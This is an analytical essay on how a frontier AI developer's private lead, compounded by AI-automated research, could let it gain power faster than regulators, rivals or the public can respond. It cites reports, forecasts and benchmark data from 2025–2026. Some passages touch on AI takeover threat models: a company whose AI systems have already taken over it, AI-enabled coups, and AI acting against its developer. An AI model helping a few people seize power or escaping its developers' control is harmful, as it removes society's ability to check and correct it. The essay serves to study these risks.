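# How a frontier AI developer's lead in capabilities could let it outpace checks from governments, rivals and regulators

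## The argument and the terms it uses

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable in the world. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Each can use its newest model in its own business before anyone else has it, including to build the next model. Some researchers argue that this head start could give a developer political power. A company with much better AI than everyone else might strengthen its position faster than governments, competitors, its own staff or the public could notice and respond.

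Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, summarizes the worry on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The leading companies are now within a few months of each other. If AI enormously speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months will mean a much larger gap in capability, and the leader's systems could outclass both human institutions and every rival AI. Society might then have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude" (Claude is Anthropic's model).

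### Why the strongest model is inside a company first

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called parameters, stored on the developer's servers. Outsiders can use it only once the company sells access over the internet or publishes the file. A model whose file is published is called an open-weight model. Before a release, the company usually tests the model and adds safeguards that limit what users can do, by training it to refuse dangerous requests and setting up filters and monitoring. Employees can use the model before this work is done. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it to the public, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research.

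This in-house use is usually called internal deployment, but researchers disagree about what the term covers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) applies it to a working system that is available only within the organisation that built it. This distinguishes internal deployment from development, when the system is not yet in operation, and from external deployment to customers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) rejects the restriction to systems available only in-house. It includes any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the same model is also on sale. Under the narrower definition, a model no longer counts as internally deployed once it is released, although staff may go on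 using it exactly as before. The wider definition suits the argument better, so internal deployment here means a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not outsiders ever get access to it.

The argument depends on the model access gap, the difference between the AI that insiders and outsiders can use at a given time. Releasing a model narrows the gap but may not close it, because employees may still be able to do much more with the latest model than customers can. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may have permission to read the company's code or launch training runs.

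### The five premises

Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. A frontier developer has a model better than any available outside.
2. It can keep that lead private.
3. Using the private model makes the lead grow.
4. The company, or a few people in it, can turn the lead into influence or power.
5. The checks on the company respond more slowly than this happens.

A check is any person or body that can notice, question, slow or stop what a developer does. Regulators, courts, rivals, employees, boards and voters are all checks.

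Insiders almost always have a better model than the public, since a model has to exist before anyone can sell it, but it is unclear how much better. In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on accounts from more than two dozen sources, that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People inside the companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

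That reporting also supports the second premise, about privacy, in the sense that the companies have kept the use of these models to themselves. The models' existence is not secret, since two dozen people talked to a journalist and an Anthropic mathematician has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased version of Claude. But the premise requires only exclusive use, which is much easier to maintain than secrecy. Secrecy matters later in the argument because it affects how soon anyone reacts.

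The first three premises can hold even if nobody at the developer intends abuse or seeks power. The employees in Mills's account want to hold models back because they fear the models are unsafe to release. Stix and colleagues also describe commercial reasons. An AI company's scarcest labour is its own researchers, so a model that can do part of their work may be worth more inside the company than on the market, and selling it would also give competitors access to it. A company could withhold its best model for any of these reasons while letting its staff use it, and its lead could grow because the model helps to build its successor.

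Intention becomes important when the lead turns into power, but even then it is not strictly necessary. Stix and colleagues sketch an unintentional route, in which governments come to depend on a company's AI for critical operations and political power gradually shifts to whoever controls it. Still, a large private lead proves little by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, argues that concentrated power does not establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone predicting that outcome must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways to correct it fail. The argument therefore depends mostly on its last two premises, and today's model access gap is only indirect evidence for them.

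### Monopoly and disobedient AI are different problems

A developer with a private lead has something nobody else has, but unlike a monopolist, it may face plenty of competition in its market. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain, gives a concentration figure of around 490 in 2025 for the organisations that produce frontier models. On the usual scale for such indices, a monopoly scores 10,000, so by that measure the industry is very competitive. But the figure is based on released models, so it leaves out any lead a developer has in an unreleased one. Conversely, a monopolist that sold every customer its best model on the day it finished training would have great power over prices and hardly any model access gap.

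The argument also differs from the better-known fear that an AI system will act against its developer's wishes, because here the AI obeys and the danger comes from the people directing it. Stix and colleagues separate the scenario in which the AI system is itself the threat from the one in which an individual, a group or a company exploits rapid AI progress to accumulate power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the second danger exists whether or not developers learn to align AI, that is, to make it pursue the goals they intend. If they succeed, they could align it to one person or a small group. Better control of AI would remove the fear of disobedience but leave this problem unsolved, or make it worse, since people seeking power could rely more on an obedient system.

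The two problems are connected in practice. A company that worries about controlling a model has a reason to keep it inside the company, which widens the gap.

### The timing condition

The premise about slow checks is a claim about speed, and it can take an exact form. Start every clock at the moment the developer first has the model in question. Then let:

- *P* be the time the developer needs to turn capability into power that others cannot easily take back;
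- *L* be the lead time, which is how long rivals need to reach the capability that the leading developer has now;
- *D* be the time others need to detect what is happening;
- *A* be the time they then need to act on it with effect.

The argument goes through only if

*P* < *L* and *P* < *D* + *A*.

The argument requires the developer to turn capability into power in less time than rivals need to catch up, and in less time than governments need to detect what it is doing and act. A close rival or a quick government is enough on its own to defeat the argument.

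In this invented example, a company finishes a model on 1 January and uses it to plan lobbying campaigns and win contracts that ministries soon cannot do without. The figures in the table are also invented and are in months.

| Invented case | *P* | *L* | *D* | *A* | *D* + *A* | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 13 | Yes |
| Regulator learns sooner | 5 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 10 | Yes |
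| Regulator learns sooner and has emergency powers | 5 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | No |
| Rival close behind | 5 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 13 | No |
| Influence takes years to build | 30 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 13 | No |

In the starting case, the company has what it wants by 1 June. The regulator finds out on 1 May, but its order does not take effect until the following February. Finding out three months earlier would not help, because earlier warning is useful only if the regulator can also act quickly.

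The real values are much harder to determine. Outsiders can estimate the lead time from public models, but this leaves out whatever the companies have not released. Detection time depends heavily on whether use is internal. When a company sells a model, Kwon and Casper observe, users report problems, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. Internal use produces none of this information. Regulators also face a circular problem, because they need information to oversee the company, but only oversight could compel the company to provide it.

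The time needed to gain power is the least certain quantity, partly because it depends on how much power is meant. Swaying a single vote on a bill might take weeks, while gaining a hold on a government that no election or court could undo would presumably take far longer, if a company could do it at all. The condition can easily hold for modest influence and fail for anything larger, so a claim that a developer "could outpace its checks" means little until the speaker says how much power the developer would gain.

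The formula also assumes that rivals who catch up will restrain the leader and that people who find out will try to stop it, but either assumption can fail. Forethought sees a serious risk even with several similarly capable companies, because the executives of any one of them could misuse their position. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that the leaders of a secret project would bring the White House in early. (He uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.) A president who already knows the secret is likely to regard a whistleblower as a traitor. Detection would then be almost immediate, at least at the top of government, but might never lead to action.

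### From Bostrom to the dispute of late 2026

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known early form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. By his definition, which Sotala (2016) quotes in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Outpacing a regulator requires far less, and a developer could meet the timing condition for many lesser kinds of power without coming close to world domination.

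An early objection concerned scale. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, participants discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output. He thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with taking everyone else's. He made an exception for abrupt, unexpected change. If AI research suddenly became the resource that mattered most, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. His exception implies that confiscation works as a check unless change happens too fast for anyone to carry it out.

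Other critics doubted that one project would ever get far enough ahead. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, answered that this did not require a sudden leap. Progress might be as gradual as the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, and a lead of between four months and three years could still be decisive. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later explained that he had mistakenly confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two companies keep all their discoveries to themselves, the leader's lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same, just as the distance between two identical cars grows when they accelerate up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public work, its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

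The correction weakens the argument because it means that lead time tends to fall as general progress speeds up, unless the leader makes a large share of the progress itself and keeps it private. Kokotajlo guessed that 30% of the strategically relevant research might be a large enough share. But as Cotra says, a lead that stays the same in months can still grow in capability. Greater capability may shorten the time needed to gain power, so the timing condition depends on whether that time or the lead time falls further.

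In the same review, Kokotajlo imagined a company taking over through "tech-enhanced lobbying, activism, and maybe some skullduggery" rather than a war against the US government. But he usually assumed that AI systems had already taken over the company.

Three publications in April 2025 described ways a few people could gain power through advanced AI. Stix and colleagues argued that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI much faster than human researchers did, could happen inside a company through software alone. Outsiders watching chip purchases would see nothing unusual, and regulators and labour movements might be unable to keep pace. Forethought's report named exclusive access to powerful AI as one of three factors that could let a small group seize a state. Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project warned that a tiny group could hold unprecedented power even if its AI were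 perfectly aligned. He had once thought the best protection was for good people to develop such AI first, but he now expected that they would be tempted by the power too.

The public dispute of late 2026 began from a different concern, that work on preventing risks could not keep up with gains in capability. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing those gains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that included a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much stronger new model to improve the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the waiting period but thought it too short, and argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible.

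The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised concentrated power most directly in this exchange. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) accepted the waiting period on condition that the public can use the model throughout it, partly to prevent "some crazy concentration of power inside the leading AI company". Without such a rule, he expects the gap between internal and public models to widen, because releasing the best model will cost its developer more and more relative to what the release brings in.

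## Why the best models stay private, and how large the gap is

Patel mainly worries that companies will stop releasing their best models. Even when companies do release them, customers can fall behind insiders because of delays, safeguards, cost and usage limits, or because insiders have better methods for getting results from a model.

### Five sources of the gap

Withholding a model creates the widest gap because it has no end date, though outsiders can still be given some access. Mills reports that some people favour keeping the strongest models in-house and selling products built on them for business, science or mathematics. Huxiu's *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "AI's Oppenheimer moment", adds that people at OpenAI have considered making Codex, the company's coding agent, the only point of access. Customers would then benefit from the best model, but only in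 ways the company allowed, while its own staff could use it without those limits.

A more familiar practice is to delay a model's release, as OpenAI did for six months with GPT-4. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary published by AI Frontiers, describes an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but would not be available to the public for months. Companies spend part of such a delay on safety testing, which the commentary supports. Customers lose little by waiting a few weeks for a slightly better model, but much more if the improvement is large.

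Safeguards can leave a gap between insiders and the public even after a model is released, since insiders may have versions without them. Outside safety researchers have complained that the filters on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, blocked parts of their ordinary work. Patel thinks it might be sensible for released models to refuse advanced machine learning research, so that America's adversaries cannot use them to build better models. But that would also stop other outsiders from using the public model for the work that does most to extend a developer's lead.

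Companies meter use in tokens, which are short fragments of text. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) compares a 36-hour research run inside a lab, which takes 31 million tokens, with a $200-a-month subscription, which yields about 3 million in the same time if the customer uses it to the limit. The lab's run uses about ten times as many tokens, but it would cost only about $1,250 at list prices, which plenty of organisations could pay. Cost is a more serious barrier for outsiders who want thousands of such runs. It could also become a barrier for everyone else if developers find more valuable uses for their chips and raise prices.

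Insiders may also get more out of the same model. They can train it further on the company's own data, or write software that connects it to internal tools and divides a job among many copies. Google's engineers, for example, have an internal coding assistant called Gemini for Google that was trained on proprietary data, according to AI Frontiers. This advantage is probably the least important of the five sources at present, because developers already tune their public models for coding, which is much of what they want internally, and skilled customers can write a lot of the surrounding software themselves.

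### What a company gains by holding back

Releasing a model takes a lot of work. The company has to build filters and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners, and involve its lawyers and press office. It also has to train the model for tasks that customers want but its own researchers do not, such as designing slides or making animated videos. Patel argues that for a company racing to improve its AI, all of this takes effort away from building the next model.

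Releases may also become unpopular. Patel thinks AI is a year or two from doing some white-collar jobs from start to finish. If every new model visibly threatens another group of workers, a company may expect that using the model quietly will cause less trouble with the public and the government than releasing it.

In return, the company gets revenue from today's customers. Patel considers this small beside what a company could earn by being first to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He supports this with a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness, in a passage reproduced in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026). According to the letter, Anthropic now accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from under a tenth in the first six months of 2026. Training, experiments and this in-house use together take up an estimated 70% or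 more of its computing power. These figures come from an investor rather than the company's accounts, but if they are roughly right, only 30% or less of the computing power serves customers, and Anthropic could speed up its research by diverting some of that share.

Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project gives reasons for secrecy as well as exclusive use. The leaders of an AGI project would fear a public backlash and rivals racing harder if they knew. Privately, they might also fear that someone would shut the project down. He compares them with the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid the atomic bomb from Congress partly because they thought Congress might cut off funding.

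Even without an intelligence explosion, a company may have commercial reasons to keep its best model private. *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, an article in the technology newsletter Big Technology, says that the best strategy depends on how far ahead a company is. If one or two companies have a long lead, they should sell access to their models at a high markup. If several companies are level, competition pushes down the price of the models, and the profit goes to whoever builds the best products on top of them. The article places OpenAI and Anthropic between these cases, with a narrow lead. A company in that position might do best to keep its newest model private and use it to build products that competitors cannot match with older models.

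The two accounts disagree about what a company with a long lead will do. Big Technology expects it to sell its best model, because no rival can undercut its price. Patel expects it to stop selling anything close to its best, because the model is worth more for research than as a product. Which account is right depends on how much the model speeds up research. If it helps only a little, the company gives up a lot of money by keeping the model private.

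### Reasons to release

Revenue is the main pressure on companies to release their best models. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) put the revenue Anthropic lost by not releasing Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model that spring, in the billions. Big Technology concedes that withholding top models would probably wipe out the revenue companies earn by selling access to them, which is a real concern for a company about to go public. Anthropic has since gone public, and its shareholders can now watch its sales. Employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profits over safety and release models that they should hold back.

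Competition also pushes developers to release their models. Big Technology estimates that five to seven companies may be at the frontier. A developer that withholds a model only slightly better than its rivals' gives customers a reason to leave and gains little exclusive capability. Recruitment probably encourages release too, since many researchers want people to use what they build.

Some of these reasons are weaker than they look. A company can impress investors and recruits by publishing what an unreleased model has done. It can also keep selling and improving an older model while its staff use the new one, so withholding its best model doesn't end its revenue. How much revenue it loses depends on how many customers would notice the difference and whether a rival offers them something better.

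OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea of hoarding in an interview that Big Technology quotes. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, and he called concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". His public commitment has some value, but he made it while his company's business was still selling access.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

The best-documented case of a company holding back a model and then releasing something close to it is from spring 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card, which describes the model and its safety tests, Anthropic reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It gave the model only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. Its stated reason, quoted in *How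 good is Mythos?*, an analysis published in May, was the model's "large increase in capabilities".

Most of Anthropic's staff had been able to use an early version since late February. The public could first buy a model of this class about three and a half months later, on 9 June, when the company released Claude Fable 5 with added safeguards. The company gave Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which was less restricted.

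A US government order then restricted public access to both models for nearly three weeks in June, and OpenAI delayed its own model, Sol, after consulting the government, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. A gap between private and public models can therefore open even when a company wants to release its model.

Even if Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos was partly marketing, its staff had a much better model than the public did that spring. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, an outside analysis of the model's hacking skills, placed it about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, thought the whole episode was hype. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he writes that Anthropic called the model too dangerous to release, then "tacked some guardrails on" and sold it. He compares this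 with 2019, when OpenAI declared GPT-2 too dangerous to release in a post whose authors included several people who later moved to Anthropic. He has a point about the pattern, and the quick release of Mythos suggests that revenue still mattered a lot to Anthropic.

Anthropic may well have been right to hold the model back. AI Frontiers had suggested using the time before a release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security companies could fix weaknesses before attackers had the same model. Glasswing did much the same, but it also gave a private company the power to choose whose software to protect first, even if Anthropic chose well.

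Fear that outsiders will misuse a model is a reason to keep it from them, but not to let employees use it to design the next one. A company that shelved the model after finishing its safety tests would address the same fear without gaining a lead. Patel compares the usual practice of withholding a model but using it internally to leaving a pit bull at home with the baby because it is too dangerous to take to the park. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility covers how it uses models itself. A company gains the same advantage from exclusive use whether it withheld the model out of caution or for profit.

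### What outsiders have measured

Kokotajlo guessed in his 2025 essay that a frontier capability typically exists for about three to nine months before the public hears of it. He drafted the essay a year before publishing it, so the guess may describe 2024 as much as 2025. The guess also covers only the delay before announcement, and a company can announce what a model has done long before it lets anyone use the model.

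Better evidence appeared on 5 November 2026, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published the results of an eleven-week study inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) charts public and internal models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, compared the best internal and public scores day by day from late February to late September. The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 counting the weeks when the public lost access to Fable.

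In *dprkay's Shortform*, a reader, dprkay (2026), identifies smaller gaps on the same chart. Two internal models share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes each pair to be different versions of the same underlying model. The internal versions score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress on a trend of 29 points a year. Brinton's average converts to about two months. That larger average probably reflects periods when insiders had an entirely new model, especially Mythos Preview before June.

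Two months is much less than Kokotajlo's guess, but it may understate the gap that matters most here. The chart dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it. A small team or the company's leaders may have had it earlier, and Kokotajlo expects companies to confine their most advanced systems to a few teams, the leadership and security staff. If a few people tried to use a private lead to gain power, they would probably belong to that group. The evidence is also incomplete. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

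Epoch AI's seven-month figure for Mythos Preview measures how far ahead of the trend in hacking ability the model arrived. It does not measure the public's wait for Fable 5, which was shorter. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* makes the same sort of comparison for general capability, and its title gives the result. It cautions that Anthropic may have tuned its models more closely to its own benchmarks, which would inflate the scores. The jump may also have come from building a larger model than usual, in which case later models could return to a slower pace.

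The name "Mythos Preview" also covers more than one model. Epoch AI found scores for an early internal version and for a much stronger one from April, and only the stronger version went to Glasswing partners. A comparison that used the early version would understate the gap. Epoch AI thinks this may explain why some people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was itself two to three months ahead of trend.

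### The unreleased models of late 2026

METR's chart ends in September, before the most dramatic accounts of the companies' in-house models. The best public evidence from this later period comes from mathematics. According to Huxiu, on 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced with a model it has never released. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used an unreleased Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. The team behind Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, verified the result.

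So each company has had at least one model that outsiders could not use and that could do mathematical research at a very high level. The proofs are weaker evidence of how far the public models fall short. To measure that gap, someone would have to give the best public model the same problems, computing power and expert help, because some of the difference might come from the computing power and the mathematicians.

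On 24 November, Mills reported that the unreleased models are "far more powerful" than the public ones, citing unnamed sources. Some were inside the companies and some outside, so a single disgruntled employee is unlikely to have invented the story. The sources also said that the internal models have not yet surpassed people in virtually every field. But the report gives no scores or dates for estimating the gap, and "far more powerful" could describe a lead of two months or a year. People worried about a model may also be more willing to talk to a journalist than people who find it unremarkable. Huxiu's article draws on the same interviews, so it is not independent confirmation.

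The companies replied on the record without saying how strong their models are or disputing the claim about the gap. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests, and that it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. A company that has a much stronger model and is unsure what to do with it could have given either reply, but so could a company with a modestly stronger model and strict rules.

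### Why months are a poor measure

A delay before release works like a lead over rivals: the same number of months means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If progress is steady, the relation is simple:

*G* = *r* × *t*

Here *G* is the gap in capability, *r* is the pace of progress and *t* is the delay before release. The table's middle row uses dprkay's trend of 29 index points a year. The row above uses half that pace, and the row below uses double.

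| Pace, in points a year | Gap left by a two-month delay | Time that a five-point gap represents |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5 | 2.4 points | 4.1 months |
| 29 | 4.8 points | 2.1 months |
| 58 | 9.7 points | 1.0 month |

A company that released every model two months late would look equally open in all three rows, but its customers would be four times as far behind in capability in the last row as in the first. In the right-hand column, the same capability gap takes fewer months to cross as progress speeds up, so someone who counts only months could wrongly conclude that the gap was closing.

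METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the figure is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. A given delay before release could therefore leave customers only slightly further behind than it used to, or almost three times as far behind, before counting any research that the company speeds up by using the model during the delay.

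Index points come largely from tasks with clear answers. A five-point lead might therefore mean a large advantage in mathematics or hacking but a small one in work that is harder to score, such as planning a lobbying campaign or negotiating with a ministry. None of these measurements tests either of those two tasks.

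## How a private lead grows through automated AI research

AI research is much more like the tasks that benchmarks measure than lobbying is, because developers can check whether code runs and whether a new training method produces a better model. A developer whose private model is good at this work can use it to build a better private model, then use that one to build the next. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement.

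### From one model to the next

Researchers improve a model through a long series of trials. They propose a change, such as a different mix of training data, then write the code for it and a test to judge the result. They train one small model with the change and one without it, and compare the two. Changes that help go on to larger trials, and the best end up in the main training run, which engineers watch for bugs and misbehaviour. Staff then switch to the finished model and start again. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) lists much the same steps and warns that a failure at any of them can hold up the whole loop.

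AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, can do some of the work at every step. Suppose agents spend a weekend testing hundreds of small changes to the training code and find ten that each cut the computing power needed by a tenth. If the savings multiply, the company can train a model of the same quality with about 35% of the computing power, or a much stronger model on the same chips. If the new model also needs less computing power to run, the company can run more copies of it, which expands its research workforce without new staff or chips.

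Developers use their newest model in this loop before outsiders have access to it, and OpenAI's figures may show this happening. At the prices customers pay, its researchers' use of agents rose from around $150 a day per researcher in early July 2026 to roughly $600 by late August. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that the rise began when staff got the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. A higher price per token could explain part of the increase.

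### What a six-month delay is worth

Suppose that research makes AI *k* times more efficient each year, so that the same computing power achieves *k* times as much. If outsiders are *L* years behind, then

gap = k^L

The table works this out for a delay of six months, so *L* is 0.5.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (*k*) | Gap left by a six-month delay | Time needed for a threefold gain |
|---|---|---|
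| 3 times | 1.7 times | 12 months |
| 9 times | 3 times | 6 months |
| 27 times | 5.2 times | 4 months |

If automation compresses a year of progress into six months, efficiency that used to triple every year now triples twice a year, for a ninefold gain. The pace of progress has doubled, although the annual gain is three times as large, because the exponential growth rate has risen from about 1.1 to 2.2 (the natural logarithms of 3 and 9). If the pace tripled, a year of progress at the old rate would take four months, and efficiency would grow 27-fold in a year.

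The formula assumes that outsiders follow the same path as insiders, only later. This is reasonable for customers waiting for a release, but it may be wrong for rivals. Stix and colleagues expect a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the companies furthest ahead are best able to extend their lead. Whether that happens depends on when rivals also speed up.

Suppose two companies are six months apart and each triples its efficiency every year. The leader's new model then lets it improve ninefold a year. If the follower speeds up to the same rate when it reaches the same capability six months later, the leader ends up three times as efficient but is still six months ahead. If the follower never speeds up, the leader is 5.2 times as efficient after a year, and the follower would need 18 months at its old pace to reach the leader's current level. So automation widens the gap in capability either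 way, but it lengthens the lead in months only if the leader has some further advantage, such as more chips or discoveries that rivals cannot copy.

The pace may also keep rising. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, it rises very steeply. The table shows how many times faster AI makes software research in that model, first for insiders and then for outsiders whose best AI is three or six months older.

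| Date | Insiders' best AI | Insiders | Three months behind | Six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | Can take over coding | 2.8x | about 2x | about 1.5x |
| February 2029 | Outperforms top human experts | 84x | 9x | 3.3x |
| May 2029 | Superintelligence | 1,700x | 84x | 9x |

The table's figures are forecasts, and the two outsider figures for June 2028 are only guesses. In June 2028, outsiders with a six-month delay would work at roughly half the insiders' speed. By February 2029, with the same delay, they would work at about one twenty-fifth of the insiders' speed. The table probably overstates the disadvantage for many outsiders, because it covers software research, and AI may speed up policy work or conceptual research much less.

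### How much of the work AI does already

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November it published new figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help in October completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

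Success also varied a lot with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. The figures overstate the improvement if researchers have learned to hand over the tasks that agents do well, and understate it if they now hand over harder ones.

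OpenAI's researchers are using agents much more. By October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. An outside laboratory paying list prices would need about $600,000 per researcher to match the median for 250 working days. In August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure counts running time, so it doesn't mean that agents accomplished three times as much as people. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to July needed at least one human intervention.

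Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports larger changes, though it measures different things. It says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

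Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. In one recurring test, Anthropic gives it code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing every correctness check. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

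Claude agents have also run a whole research project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They measured how much of the gap between poor and ideal supervision each method closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the question and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so a method that works on a small model may be useless for improving the next Claude.

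The lead depends on how much faster the company's models improve, and the best evidence on this is METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. According to Globaia, a website that summarises the findings, METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and attributes around 80% of the speed-up to AI. That would mean AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier rate. METR also ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause.

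Engineers merge eight times as much code and staff feel four times as productive, while the models improve twice as fast. The three figures cover different months, but it makes sense that code output grows most and model improvement least. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as long-deferred clean-up, and researchers spend some of the time they save waiting for experiments. Estimates of how fast a lead grows should therefore start from the twofold speed-up in model improvement.

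Even that number should be read with care, because progress can accelerate without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90% to April 2024, when AI could do little research by itself. That acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025. Amodei, however, wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its ability to build the next generation. METR's estimate supports him on the cause, but "drastically" is a strong word for a speed-up that METR thinks could be as small as 1.3 times.

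METR also found that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". AI is therefore already speeding up the development of better AI, but people still do essential parts of the work.

### When software alone could cause an explosion

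*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) examines whether progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips if AI could do all the research. Better software gives the company more and better AI researchers on the same chips, but it also uses up the easier discoveries, so each further improvement takes more work. Continued acceleration depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of further discoveries.

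Their key parameter, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. The condition for an explosion is

*r* > 1

If *r* is one, each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. But the AI workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes the same time and progress is exponential. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research with twice the workforce, so it takes twice as long as the last. If *r* is two, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as much research with twice the workforce, so it takes less time than the last. The table assumes that AI does all the research and that the first doubling takes six months.

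| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |
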